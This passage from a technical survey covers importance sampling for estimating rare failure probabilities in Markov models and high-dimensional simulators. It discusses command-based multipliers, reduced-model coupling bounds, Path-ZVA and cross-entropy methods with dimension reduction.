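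Increasing b further makes nearly every run fail, but it makes the estimator worse. When b is above about 0.993, the variance is infinite, because each extra fall and rise increases the squared weight by a larger factor than it reduces the probability of drawing the run. At b = 1 the simulation produces only the direct path, and every run has a weight of exactly 1/121. The sample variance is then zero, and the output gives no sign that the estimate omits 8% of the failure probability.

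### The chemical network and the repair model

Jégourel and colleagues tested the algorithm on a chain of three reactions, in which A and B form C, C decays to D, and D decays to E. The system starts with 1,000 molecules each of A and B. One of the rare events is the number of D molecules ever reaching 470. They tried random multipliers, with 1,000 runs per attempt, until at least one run reached the event. This took at most ten attempts for every threshold they tested. After 20 rounds of 1,000 runs, the variance was about 10⁷ times lower than that of plain Monte Carlo.

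That factor depends on the sample variance, which they warn may be a very poor guide to the true variance. In the experiment, for example, the first set of multipliers appeared to have a very low variance, but later rounds showed that this was wrong. The number of runs that reached the event also sometimes fell while the proposal was improving, so counting successes would have been misleading too.

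This model has about 168 million reachable states, not far above the 10⁸ or so that Jégourel and colleagues give as the typical limit for exhaustive methods. They put its size at about 10¹⁵ states, but that figure counts every way to choose five populations between 0 and 1,000. Most of those combinations are unreachable, because the number of times each reaction has happened determines the state and no reaction can happen more often than the one before it. No reaction runs backwards, so an exact calculation could work through the reachable states once, in order. The network therefore demonstrates scale less strongly than it seems to, though the algorithm needed only three multipliers and no list of states.

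The repair model allows a firmer check because PRISM can solve it exactly. It has six types of component, with 5, 4, 6, 3, 7 and 5 components, which gives 6 × 5 × 7 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 40,320 states. Failure rates are between 0.001 and 0.005, and repair rates are between 1 and 2. The system starts with everything working, and the rare event is that all components of one type are broken before everything works again. Each type has one failure command and one repair command, which gives twelve multipliers. With 10,000 runs per round, the estimates after the first two rounds averaged 1.7% below the exact probability. The sample variance was more than 10⁵ times lower than with plain Monte Carlo.

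The fitted multipliers make repairs less likely, as expected. For four of the six types, the repair command eventually stopped appearing in failing runs, and repeated halving then drove its multiplier towards zero. Failures that include such a repair drop out of the sample, just as the longer paths do in the fault counter at b = 1. The exact value shows that these failures contribute little here, but for a model too large to solve, one could not tell from the same output how much they contribute.

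### The same system in different words

Two descriptions of the same system can give different proposals. Suppose the fault counter had four commands, with a separate rise and fall for each of the counts 1 and 2. A fall from 1 ends the run without a failure, so no failing run contains it, and halving drives its multiplier towards zero. From 2, the best upward probability is 111/121, or about 0.917. In the limit, every run fails with a weight of exactly 1/111, so a single run gives the exact failure probability. The two-command version has to use the same upward probability in both states, and its optimum of 0.959 is the average of 1 and 0.917.

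Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012) showed the effect in a conference talk on the algorithm, using a repair model with 125 states and a failure probability of 1.177 × 10⁻⁷. With nine commands, the estimate was 1.170 × 10⁻⁷, with a margin of 0.10 × 10⁻⁷. With six, it was 0.981 × 10⁻⁷, with a margin of 0.25 × 10⁻⁷. If both versions used the same number of runs, the six-command version would need about six times as many runs to match the precision of the nine-command version.

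Splitting commands until each covers a single transition gives Ridder's Markov chain method, whose family contains the zero-variance distribution, but again leaves far more parameters than the failing runs can determine. Jégourel and colleagues observe that people usually write commands to be compact, without sampling in mind, and they hoped to extend the algorithm to suggest better parametrisations. Some failures require splitting a command. For example, if a tank must fill and then empty before it fails, one multiplier on the inflow command can help with only one of the two stages.

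### Deadlines, stalled searches and false convergence

Chemists had arrived at one multiplier per reaction slightly earlier. Daigle, Roh and colleagues (2010), in *Automated estimation of rare event probabilities in biochemical systems*, also change the waiting times, which Jégourel and colleagues leave alone. This is important when failure has a deadline, since a system may need to act faster than usual to fail in time. It also simplifies the fit. If the run spends time τ_t in state s_t, the best multiplier is

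λ_k = Σ I w U_k / Σ I w Σ_t r_k(s_t) τ_t

The right-hand side contains no unknown multipliers, so each command has its own closed formula. Daigle and colleagues use the multilevel algorithm, so they need a score for each run but don't need any failing runs at the start. For one event in a model of yeast cells, they cut the projected simulation time from 600 years to three hours.

Roh (2018) reports in *Data-Driven Method for Efficient Characterization of Rare Event Probabilities in Biochemical Systems* that the staged search sometimes converges very slowly or not at all. The paper adds a step that detects this from past rounds and pushes the system further towards the event. Roh, Gillespie and Petzold (2010) instead let a reaction's multiplier depend on the state.

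Ahmadi, Thomas and colleagues (2023) set the multipliers by hand in *A Comparison of Weighted Stochastic Simulation Methods* and found that poor choices can cause false convergence, where the estimate is wrong but its confidence interval is narrow. In their simplest example, one of four reactions happens, with rates of 100, 0.01, 0.01 and 1, and any of the last three counts as the rare event. Its probability is 0.0101, nearly all of it from the fourth reaction. They multiplied the second and third rates by 10⁵ and left the fourth unchanged. In 62% of 10,000 experiments with 1,000 runs each, the fourth reaction never occurred, and the estimate was about 51 times too low with a narrow confidence interval. In the other 38%, the estimate was at least twice too high, with a very wide interval. Poorly chosen multipliers also caused false convergence in all four of the larger models they tested.

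Fitting the multipliers would avoid this mistake from a good starting distribution. Even the nominal rates would produce about ten successes in 1,000 runs, almost all through the fourth reaction. From the hand-set multipliers, however, 62% of first rounds would contain no success through that reaction, and the halving rule would then make this most important reaction even rarer. Because fitting can further reduce the sampling of important paths that the starting distribution already undersamples, the choice of start matters more than its brief treatment in 2012 suggests. In *Command-based importance sampling for statistical model checking*, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2016) added simple algorithms for that choice, but still describe error bounds as an open challenge.

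### Reading more from the text than the rates

Software can also analyse the commands before simulation. *Importance Sampling for Stochastic Timed Automata* (Jegourel, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for models with clocks and deadlines. The method first identifies the states from which failure is impossible, then samples only steps that avoid them, in proportion to their original probabilities. No failing run can then have a weight above one, so the variance cannot exceed that of plain Monte Carlo.

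In one of their examples, the system waits for a random time between 0 and 10⁶ and then goes to A or B with equal probability, but A is open only during the last unit of time. The probability of reaching A is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Once the sampler removes the dead ends, every run reaches A with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a single run gives the exact probability. The gain is smaller when dead ends are only part of the difficulty. In the fault counter, zero is the only dead end, and avoiding it lowers the relative variance from 110 to 8.3, while the fitted multiplier lowers it to 0.11. However, removing dead ends takes no training runs and cannot exclude a path to failure.

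Ray and Thakkar apply a similar idea to ordinary source code with random inputs. Their tool, DiSE, divides the inputs according to the program's branches, uses a logic solver to determine the outcome for whole regions, and samples only from the regions that remain. In their example, a safety monitor always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the probability. One solver call covers that region, so each draw from the rest is 176 times as informative as a draw from the full distribution. DiSE requires a deterministic program with a finite set of inputs, so a program that makes random choices must take its random seed as an input.

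## Approximating the zero-variance distribution with a reduced model

Removing dead ends requires knowing only whether failure is still possible from each state. If we also knew the probability of failure from each state, we could build a proposal whose estimate has zero variance. We don't know these probabilities for a model that needs simulating, but a simpler model can provide upper bounds on them. Sampling with these bounds gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of runs.

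### The zero-variance transition rule

Consider a Markov chain that moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, s′) until it either fails or ends safely. Let μ(s) be the probability of failure from s, so that μ is 1 at a failure and 0 at a safe end. The zero-variance proposal multiplies each transition probability by the ratio of the failure probabilities at its two ends:

Q(s, s′) = P(s, s′) μ(s′)/μ(s)

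The new probabilities sum to one because μ(s) is the average of μ(s′) over the next step.

In the fault counter, where each step is a rise with probability 1/11, the failure probability is 1/111 from one fault, 11/111 from two and 1 from three. The upward probabilities become

from 1: (1/11) × (11/111)/(1/111) = 1

from 2: (1/11) × 1/(11/111) = 111/121 ≈ 0.917

These are the values that the four-command version of the model approached by fitting. Each move has weight P(s, s′)/Q(s, s′) = μ(s)/μ(s′), so over a run that ends in failure all the intermediate terms cancel:

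w = [μ(s₀)/μ(s₁)] × [μ(s₁)/μ(s₂)] × … × [μ(s_{T−1})/1] = μ(s₀)

This is why every run of the four-command version had the same weight in the limit, however often it went back and forth between 1 and 2.

The rule is circular, since it needs μ for every state. The obvious way out is to replace μ by an approximation v and rescale the transition probabilities so that they sum to one. Define

h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) v(s′)/v(s)

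where the sum runs over the possible next states. The weight of a failing run is then

w = v(s₀) × h(s₀) × h(s₁) × … × h(s_{T−1})

With the true probabilities every h is 1. With an approximation the weights vary, and the errors multiply along the run.

In the fault counter, only the value at state 1 affects the proposal, because runs from 1 always go up. If we use 1/121, the probability of the direct path alone, the relative variance is 0.0006. Overestimating the value is safer than underestimating it. A value ten times too high raises the relative variance to 0.62, while one ten times too low raises it to 2.6. If the value is more than about 13 times too low, the variance is infinite, because the proposal rarely visits a state that failing runs often pass through.

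In *Adaptive Importance Sampling Technique for Markov Chains Using Stochastic Approximation*, Ahamed, Borkar and Juneja instead learn the proposal during the simulation, updating it after every transition. They prove that the proposal settles near the zero-variance distribution for chains with finitely many states.

### Solving a smaller chain that fails more often

Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, published in 2012, use an approximation that provably overestimates failure. Their method has three steps:

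1. Write a smaller model and a map f that assigns each state of the full chain to a state of the small one. A model checker computes the small model's failure probabilities μ•, and v(s) = μ•(f(s)) becomes the approximation.
2. Prove that h(s) ≤ 1 in every state, so that the average of v after one step never exceeds its value before the step.
3. Simulate the full chain with the probabilities P(s, s′) v(s′)/v(s), without rescaling them. They sum to h(s), and the leftover probability 1 − h(s) leads to a sink, where the run ends and counts as zero.

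Without rescaling, the weights cancel as they do under the exact rule. Every failing run has the same weight, v(s₀), so no run can dominate the sum. Every other run counts as zero, so the estimate is v(s₀) times the share of runs that fail. The number of failing runs has a binomial distribution, so an ordinary exact interval for a proportion, multiplied by v(s₀), is a valid interval for the failure probability.

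Suppose we could solve the fault counter only with a repair rate of 5 instead of 10. Then v is 1/31 from one fault and 6/31 from two. From state 1, the proposal moves up with probability 6/11 and to the sink with probability 5/11. Overall, 31 in 111 runs fail, each with weight 1/31, which gives the correct average of 1/111.

The relative variance is v(s₀)/μ(s₀) − 1. If the small model overestimates the failure probability by a factor of two, 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. If it overestimates by a factor of 1,000, the same accuracy takes about 100,000 runs. A poor reduction therefore widens the confidence interval but does not invalidate it. Even before simulation, v(s₀) is an upper bound on the failure probability. If none of n runs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit falls to about 3v(s₀)/n, which may be enough to show that a system meets an agreed limit.

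Barbot and colleagues rescale the probabilities in any state where h exceeds 1. The weights can then take any value from v(s₀) upwards, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Proving the bound by coupling

The full chain has too many states to check h(s) ≤ 1 in each one. Barbot and colleagues instead prove the inequality by coupling, which means running two copies of a chain on the same random events and comparing them.

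In the example of two queues in series, failure means that N jobs are in the system before it empties. The reduced model allows at most R jobs in the second queue, and the map f moves any excess back to the first. The two models make matching moves except when the full model's second queue is longer than R and station 2 finishes a job. The full model's new state then still maps to one with R jobs in the second queue, while the reduced model goes to a state with R − 1 jobs there and one more in the first queue. The inequality holds if failure is at least as likely from the reduced model's new state as from the mapped state.

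To prove that, we start one copy of the reduced model in each state and give both copies the same arrivals and services. The copy with more jobs in the first queue also has at least as many jobs in total. An arrival, a service at station 1 and a service at station 2 each preserve both comparisons. So whenever the other copy overflows, this copy has overflowed too, and its failure probability is at least as high. The argument uses no numerical values, so it holds for every arrival rate, service rate and N.

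The proof was done by hand, and a mistake in it would invalidate the interval. The simulation partly checks the proof, because it computes h in every state it visits and would reveal any value above one in those states.

### How much the reduction saves

Barbot and colleagues used the same number of runs to repeat the N = 50 test that Dupuis and colleagues had used to try their state-dependent tilts. The new interval was more than six times narrower, and the estimate was within 0.02% of the exact value.

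Larger tests used rates that were closer to equal and a second model, in which players move along 15 cells and can block one another. Failure there means that a majority of players reach the far end before a majority reach the near end. The reduced version leaves out blocking, so the players become independent and only the number in each cell matters. The table compares total times, including the time to solve the reduced model.

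| Model | States | Failure probability | PRISM, exact | Reduced-model sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues, N = 500 | 251,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Queues, N = 1,000 | 1 million | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁵ | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Queues, N = 5,000 | 25 million | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰ | over 12 hours | 69 minutes |
| Seven players | 170 million | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 37 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Eleven players | 8 trillion | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | too large | 19 hours |

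The abstract reports time reductions of up to a factor of 10¹²⁰ without naming the baseline. It must be plain Monte Carlo, which would need an infeasible 10¹³¹ or so runs to reach a 10% error for N = 5,000. The measured savings over the exact solver are modest until the model becomes too large for that solver. The result for eleven players is more useful, because the exact solver cannot give an answer there.

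The method performed worse in two other tests on the queues. In one, failure means the second queue reaches N jobs before it empties, and the first queue has no limit. The reduced model treats the first queue as inexhaustible once it holds R jobs. For N = 1,000, the reduced model overestimated the failure probability by a factor of about 80, and the interval from 3,000 runs was as wide as the estimate. In the other test, the second queue has to fill before the first does. Barbot and colleagues proved the inequality for their reduction, but the reduction overestimated the failure probability so much that they call the results unsatisfactory.

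### Following the shortest paths to failure

Reliability engineers can often build the approximation v without designing a second model, because failures in their systems are much rarer than repairs. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, set v(s) to the probability of the most probable path from s to failure. Finding that path is a shortest-path problem in which each step has length −ln P(s, s′).

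They tested a version that adds up three such paths on a system with 12 components of each of three types. The system fails when fewer than two components of any type are working. For a failure probability of 3.9 × 10⁻²⁸, about 90 runs would give a 10% error. An older method, balanced failure biasing, gives component failures a fixed total probability at each step and divides it equally among them. After about a million runs, this method's estimate was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, twelve orders of magnitude too low.

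Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, automate the search. They write each transition probability as a constant times a power of a small number ε, typically power 0 for repairs and 1 for failures. The powers along a path add up, and the dominant paths are those with the smallest total. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Search forwards from the start, in order of increasing power, until the search has covered every state that is no harder to reach than failure.
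2. Replace any cycle that has power 0 by its exits, with probabilities found by solving a small set of equations. Otherwise infinitely many paths could be dominant.
3. Work backwards from failure to find v(s), the total probability of the dominant paths from s. States just outside the searched set count as failures in this calculation.
4. Simulate with the rescaled transition rule. If a run leaves the searched set, return to the nominal probabilities for the rest of it.

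If the searched set and its border are finite, the relative error vanishes as ε goes to 0. A simpler version replaces v by ε raised to the smallest total power, and its relative error stays bounded. In a system with four components of each of two types, 10,000 runs gave a 95% interval of ±0.10% at a failure probability of 10⁻³ and ±0.01% at 10⁻⁹. Balanced failure biasing gave ±1.0% and ±1.55%.

Cycles matter most when a crew waits for a second breakdown before it starts repairs on one type of component. Meanwhile, a component of another type may fail and be repaired many times. In the example by Reijsbergen and colleagues, each such cycle has a nominal probability close to one, but balanced failure biasing reduces it to a quarter. Runs with many cycles therefore become rare and have very large weights. With 10,000 runs, balanced failure biasing estimated 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ ± 20% for a true probability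 of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, while Path-ZVA was correct to four digits.

For a fault-tolerant database with 14.8 billion states, the search covered 87 states and 1,060 neighbours. The estimated quantity was the share of time the database is down, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. In two minutes of simulation, Path-ZVA reached ±0.19% and plain Monte Carlo ±8.1%, which makes Path-ZVA about 1,800 times as efficient after allowing for search time. On a control system with 39 component types, the search took eight minutes and the gain was about 3,600-fold. A specialised method from 2006 did even better, though on different hardware.

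PRISM was usually quicker where it could run. It typically solved a distributed database model within a second under three of the four repair policies. The fourth policy repairs components in the order they failed, so the state must record that order, and the number of states rises from about 420,000 to 2.1 billion. Path-ZVA handled this case with 39 seconds of search and ten seconds of simulation.

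Unlike the coupling method, Path-ZVA has a guarantee only in the limit of small ε. Its confidence interval for a single model relies on the usual normal approximation. It also works less well when a system is reliable because it has many spares rather than because each part rarely fails. The search then covers many more states, and the many paths slightly less probable than the dominant ones can together outweigh them. In the test by L'Ecuyer and Tuffin with 12 components of each type, when the failure rates were raised a hundredfold, the three chosen paths accounted for only 5% of the failure probability of 6.0 × 10⁻⁸. Their best refinement would have needed about 400,000 runs to reach a 10% error.

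### Adding a deadline

Many specifications include a time limit, such as overflow within 100 seconds. In *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny extend the coupling method to this case. They first add dummy events that change nothing, so that events occur at the same rate λ in every state. The number of events by time τ then has a Poisson distribution, and the failure probability is

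μ_τ = Σ e^(−λτ) (λτ)ⁿ/n! × μₙ

where μₙ is the probability of failing within n steps. The method estimates each μₙ separately, truncates the sum, and adds the truncation error to the combined interval.

The reduced model now needs a failure probability for every state and every number of remaining steps, which can fill the memory. Barbot and colleagues therefore offer versions that store only some of these probabilities and recompute the others. They tested the method on a row of queues, estimating the probability that it holds more than 50 jobs before it empties and within 100 time units. PRISM was faster for four queues or fewer. With five queues and 345 million states, the method took under ten minutes and 0.3 to 0.44 gigabytes of memory, compared with 88 minutes and 8.4 gigabytes for PRISM, and the estimates agreed. With eight queues and 45 trillion states, the method took about three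 days to estimate a probability of 1.05 × 10⁻⁹.

### Runs that might never end

In an infinite chain, a run can continue forever without failing or reaching a state from which failure is impossible, in which case its simulation never stops. A chain is decisive if such runs have probability zero. Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad (2024), in *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains*, prove that simulation ends with probability one exactly when the chain is decisive. They use importance sampling to make non-decisive chains decisive, whether or not failure is rare.

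Their method gives each state a level, such as the height of a stack, that can fall by at most one per step. The reduced model is a random walk that goes up with probability r > ½ and down otherwise. The walk ever reaches level 0 from level m with probability κᵐ, where κ = (1−r)/r, so there is no need to solve an infinite system of equations. The bound holds if, above some level, the ratio of the probability of moving up to that of moving down is at least as large in the full chain as in the walk. Making this inequality strict ensures the new chain is decisive. Below that level, the simulation keeps the nominal probabilities.

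For example, suppose a chain goes up one level with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. With r = 0.6, κ is 2/3. The upward probability becomes 0.7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.467 and the downward probability becomes 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.45. The remaining 0.083 goes to the sink, so every run of the new chain ends, although the original chain may climb forever.

The sink again leaves only two possible weights, so the confidence interval is valid. Instead of simulating, one can explore the new chain's paths systematically until they account for almost all the probability. On a small chain with two states per level, this reached an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ in 10 milliseconds, while simulation took 135 seconds to reach 10⁻⁴. On a larger model with a stack, simulation was always at least as fast, and its time hardly depended on r. Exploration became very slow when r was poorly chosen.

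### What the user has to supply

To use Path-ZVA, the user supplies only a test for failure, a test for the safe end, a function that lists the possible next states with their probabilities, and a value for ε. The software can use ε to assign a power to each transition. A value of ε just below 1 concentrates the simulation on a single path, while giving every transition power 0 turns the whole model into one cycle to be solved exactly.

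The coupling method requires much more of the user, who has to invent a reduced model that is small enough to solve, provably overestimates the probability of failure from every state, and does not overestimate it by much. These requirements conflict, because the interaction that makes a model large may also make its failure rare. In the queue examples, the user also has to choose the cut-off R, which Barbot and colleagues did by experimenting with smaller systems. They suggested that theorem provers could do the coupling proofs, but in 2024 Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad still listed the automatic construction of suitable reductions as future work.

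## Whether importance sampling survives high dimension

Samplers centred on the most probable failure point have worked with thousands of inputs, while the cross-entropy method with a fitted covariance matrix can fail with 30. Whether importance sampling works in high dimension depends on how many coordinates of the proposal differ from the nominal distribution and how accurately the sampler has set them.

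### Small errors in many coordinates

Suppose that a model fails when one standard normal input exceeds 5, and that it has d other standard normal inputs with no effect on failure. The proposal should leave those alone. A sampler that does not know this may fit a slightly wrong distribution to each of them. An input with mean δ instead of 0 multiplies the relative second moment M by exp(δ²). An input with variance v instead of 1 multiplies it by

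v/√(2v − 1)

for v above one half. With d such inputs, the factor applies d times. The table gives the draws needed for a 10% relative error when the proposal correctly moves the important input's mean to 5.

| Error in each irrelevant input | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 570 | 570 |
| Mean 0.1 instead of 0 | 640 | 1,700 | 15 million |
| Variance 0.9 instead of 1 | 610 | 1,100 | 330,000 |
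| Variance 0.8 instead of 1 | 820 | 17,000 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

Plain Monte Carlo needs 350 million draws in every column. The last entry overstates how many draws importance sampling needs in practice, because it comes mostly from weights that a real run would almost never draw. The rule that importance sampling needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the divergence from the zero-variance distribution to the proposal, gives about 3.5 million for the last case and the same for plain sampling. Misjudging a thousand irrelevant variances by 20% therefore cancels the gain from knowing where the failure is.

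Learned proposals can easily have errors this large. As a rule of thumb, fitting k parameters to m equally weighted failures adds about k/(2m) to D. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix has 5,150 parameters in 100 dimensions, so fitting it to 1,000 failures adds about 2.6 to D and multiplies exp(D) by about 13. In practice the weights are unequal, which reduces the effective sample size. In the cross-entropy method, errors in each round's proposal also make the weights used to fit the next one more uneven.

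### Failures that need every input

Leaving some inputs untilted does not help if they all matter. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, study a failure that occurs only when all d Gaussian inputs exceed their thresholds. The most probable failure point has every input at its threshold, so the exponential tilt moves each mean there. For d independent standard normal inputs with the same threshold b, M grows roughly as (1.25b)^d as b rises. This growth is polynomial in b, so the tilt is logarithmically efficient for any fixed d, but with ten inputs M grows as the tenth power of b. If d grows while b stays fixed, M grows exponentially in d, and the tilt can lose logarithmic efficiency.

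Their formula also gives the effect of dimension at a fixed failure probability, here 2.87 × 10⁻⁷:

| Inputs that must exceed the threshold | Threshold | Share of draws that fail | Draws for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 570 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 3% | 25,000 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.0001% | 110 million |

With 20 inputs, failure requires an unlikely combination of individually ordinary values, like 20 heads in a row. The tilt can therefore shift the means very little, and it still needs about a third as many draws as plain Monte Carlo.

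The example is evidence against the tilt more than against importance sampling in general. Drawing each input from its own distribution, restricted to values above the threshold, would give the exact answer in one run. But this works only because the failure condition splits into a separate condition on each input, which it doesn't in most simulators. Bai and colleagues call their analysis a first step and plan to study other failure regions and estimators.

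### Changing only the directions that matter

In many engineering models, failure depends mainly on a few combinations of the inputs. For example, the stress at one point of a metal plate depends on the stiffness of the whole plate, but the equations smooth out most of its local variation. In *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) look for these combinations and change the proposal only along them.

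They start from the improved cross-entropy method and its smoothed failure indicator h. The gradient of ln h points in the direction in which a run gets closer to failure fastest. Averaging over the nominal distribution reweighted by h gives the matrix

H = E[∇ln h(X) ∇ln h(X)ᵀ]

Each eigenvector of H is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue ηᵢ is the average squared slope of ln h along that direction. If the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, all the gradients are parallel, so H has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

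Now keep the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and replace h by its average over all the other directions. The divergence from the original smoothed target to this simplified one is at most

½(η_{r+1} + … + η_d)

Uribe and colleagues choose the smallest r for which this bound is below 0.01. An extra divergence of 0.01 would raise exp(D) by only 1%. Each round of their algorithm then has four steps:

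1. Draw runs from the current proposal, and compute the score and its gradient for each.
2. Make h sharper, reweight the runs and estimate H from them.
3. Compute the eigenvectors and choose r.
4. Fit a Gaussian in those r directions, and keep the nominal distribution in all the others.

The untouched directions contribute a factor of exactly one to every weight, so the errors in the first table cannot arise there.

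The bound holds for the exact H, but the algorithm uses an estimate of H from a limited number of runs. The bound also covers only the smoothed target, because the eigenvalues grow without limit as h approaches the sharp indicator. Even if the subspace is right, a Gaussian may fit the failures within it badly.

The tests are nevertheless strong. For a failure that depends on the sum of the inputs, Uribe and colleagues tried 2, 358 and 1,000 inputs, with failure probabilities from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻¹⁰. The coefficient of variation did not depend on the number of inputs or the failure probability, though with only 100 runs per round it did depend on which smooth function they used. A second test used a failure boundary that also curves in one other direction. The algorithm found r = 2, and with 1,000 runs per round it estimated 6.61 × 10⁻⁶ for a true probability of 6.62 × 10⁻⁶.

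The third test was a randomly loaded steel plate with a hole. The model had 868 inputs for the randomly varying stiffness and one for the load, and failure meant that the stress near the hole exceeded 320 megapascals. The final subspace had three or four dimensions on average. The baseline was subset simulation, which engineers commonly use in high dimension.

| | Runs of the model | Gradients | Average estimate | Coefficient of variation |
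|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced cross-entropy, 100 runs per round | 2,396 | 675 | 3.57 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0% |
| Reduced cross-entropy, 500 runs per round | 3,685 | 3,037 | 3.62 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3% |
| Subset simulation | 16,200 | none | 3.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.5% |

Subset simulation would need about 300,000 runs to reach a coefficient of variation of 5%. The new method reaches 5% partly by design, because it samples until its own estimate of the coefficient of variation falls to that level. The two methods' averages differ by 3% to 5%, at most about two standard errors, so there is no clear sign that the reduced proposal misses part of the failure region.

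Uribe and colleagues' method keeps all 869 inputs random and restricts only the change of distribution, so it does not simplify the model. They also ran subset simulation on simplified versions of the plate, with fewer stiffness inputs, and the failure probability changed.

### One direction, without gradients

Many simulators do not supply gradients. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, use information that the cross-entropy method has already computed. The weighted mean of the elite samples points from the origin towards the failures. Failures lie in a thin layer beyond the boundary, so their variance along this direction is small. El Masri and colleagues fit that one variance and leave every other variance at one. If u is the unit vector along the mean and v the fitted variance, the proposal's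 covariance matrix is

I + (v − 1)uuᵀ

This leaves d + 1 parameters to estimate, or 101 instead of 5,150 for d = 100. The method needs no extra runs and works even if the score is not differentiable.

In the simplest test, a run fails when the sum of its d inputs reaches 3√d, which gives a failure probability of 1.35 × 10⁻³ for every d. Each method used about 8,000 runs in total. The table gives the typical relative error over 100 repetitions.

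| Inputs | Full covariance | Separate variance for each input | Mean direction only | Mean direction, improved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 100 | no convergence | 7.4% | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 300 | no convergence | 27.6% | 12.6% | 7.3% |

Changing the settings could make the full-covariance method stop, but its estimates were then often below 10⁻¹⁰. Plain Monte Carlo with 8,000 runs would have an error of about 30%, so at 300 inputs the mean-direction methods reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of 6 to 17.

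Their error still grows with dimension, probably because they estimate the mean in all d coordinates. An elite sample of 270 runs, as in the 300-input test, leaves an error of at least about 0.06 in each coordinate. Over 300 coordinates, this multiplies M by about three. The gradient-based method avoids the problem because it moves the mean only within the chosen subspace.

El Masri and colleagues restrict their method to problems with a single failure region. If failures lie on opposite sides of the origin, their mean is zero and gives no direction to project on. The mean can also miss an important direction. In the curved-boundary test that Uribe and colleagues used, failures have a variance of only about 0.05 in the curved direction, which is perpendicular to the mean.

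### Why a covariance matrix is hard to learn

Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, explain why full covariance matrices are so hard to estimate by importance sampling. They use n draws from a Gaussian proposal to estimate the covariance matrix of a d-dimensional standard Gaussian vector conditioned on failure. A number of draws proportional to d is enough when the samples are equally weighted, but not when they carry importance weights.

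Let w be a failure's weight divided by p, and let μ be the mean of the failures. A draw x then adds

(w/n)(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

to the estimate. The squared length of a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions is about d, so this single term has an eigenvalue of about wd/n. The true matrix has eigenvalues of order one. One draw with a weight well above n/d therefore creates a large variance in a direction where there is none. Beh and colleagues prove that the largest such term decides the outcome. If (d/n) × (largest weight) goes to zero, so does the relative error of the matrix, and if it goes to infinity, the error does too. Estimating the failure probability itself is easier, since the consistency theorem for importance sampling requires only that a typical failure's w be small compared with n.

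The largest weight depends on how narrow the proposal is. Suppose the proposal has variance λ < 1 in some direction where the nominal variance is 1. The most extreme of n draws lies about √(2λ ln n) from the centre in that direction, and its weight is about n^(1−λ). The estimate then needs n/d to exceed n^(1−λ), which means

n > d^(1/λ)

For d = 100, this is about 300 draws if λ = 0.8, but 10,000 if λ = 0.5 and 100 million if λ = 0.25.

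Polynomial growth of the learning sample with the dimension d is always enough, at any power above 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the proposal's covariance matrix. Whether the sample must grow that fast depends on the failure region. The threshold is d^(1/λ) if the proposal is narrow only in directions irrelevant to failure, and it can also be d^(1/λ) if the proposal is narrow in exactly the right direction, for instance when it is centred at the origin and failure means exceeding a fixed value in that direction. For other regions, the threshold can be d raised to any power between 1 and 1/λ.

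The theorem assumes that failure depends on a bounded number of directions and that p stays above some positive constant as d grows. Beh and colleagues call the second assumption crucial and say that the case of shrinking p is essentially unknown. The early rounds of the cross-entropy method, whose intermediate events have probabilities of around 10%, fit this assumption better than the last rounds do. The formula certainly can't be used to choose sample sizes for rare failures. A standard normal variable has a variance of 0.033 conditional on exceeding 5, and with this value as λ, d^(1/λ) is about 10⁶⁰ at d = 100. Yet when Beh and colleagues tested this case, projecting on the mean gave satisfactory estimates with 10,000 learning draws per round.

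Projection probably avoids this problem because it uses only one number from the covariance matrix, the variance along a fixed unit vector u. Each draw adds w(u·(x − μ))²/n to the estimate of that variance, a term with no factor of d. This holds only if u is not derived from the noisy matrix.

The tests fit that explanation. Beh and colleagues compared projection on the mean with projection on the eigenvector that has the smallest eigenvalue, on three problems with 100 or 334 inputs and failure probabilities between 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. With the standard cross-entropy method, the eigenvector version either failed to converge or had errors near 100% on all three. The mean version worked on two problems and did better than the eigenvector version on the third, which has a curved boundary, though that problem remained difficult.

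They point out that the better version also had the larger smallest eigenvalue, as the theorem would suggest. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix can never exceed the variance along any other direction, so for the same fitted matrix the eigenvector version always gives the narrower proposal. The improved method's result on the linear problem is more informative, since the eigenvector version ended up with the larger smallest eigenvalue there and was also slightly more accurate.

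### Putting a floor under the variance

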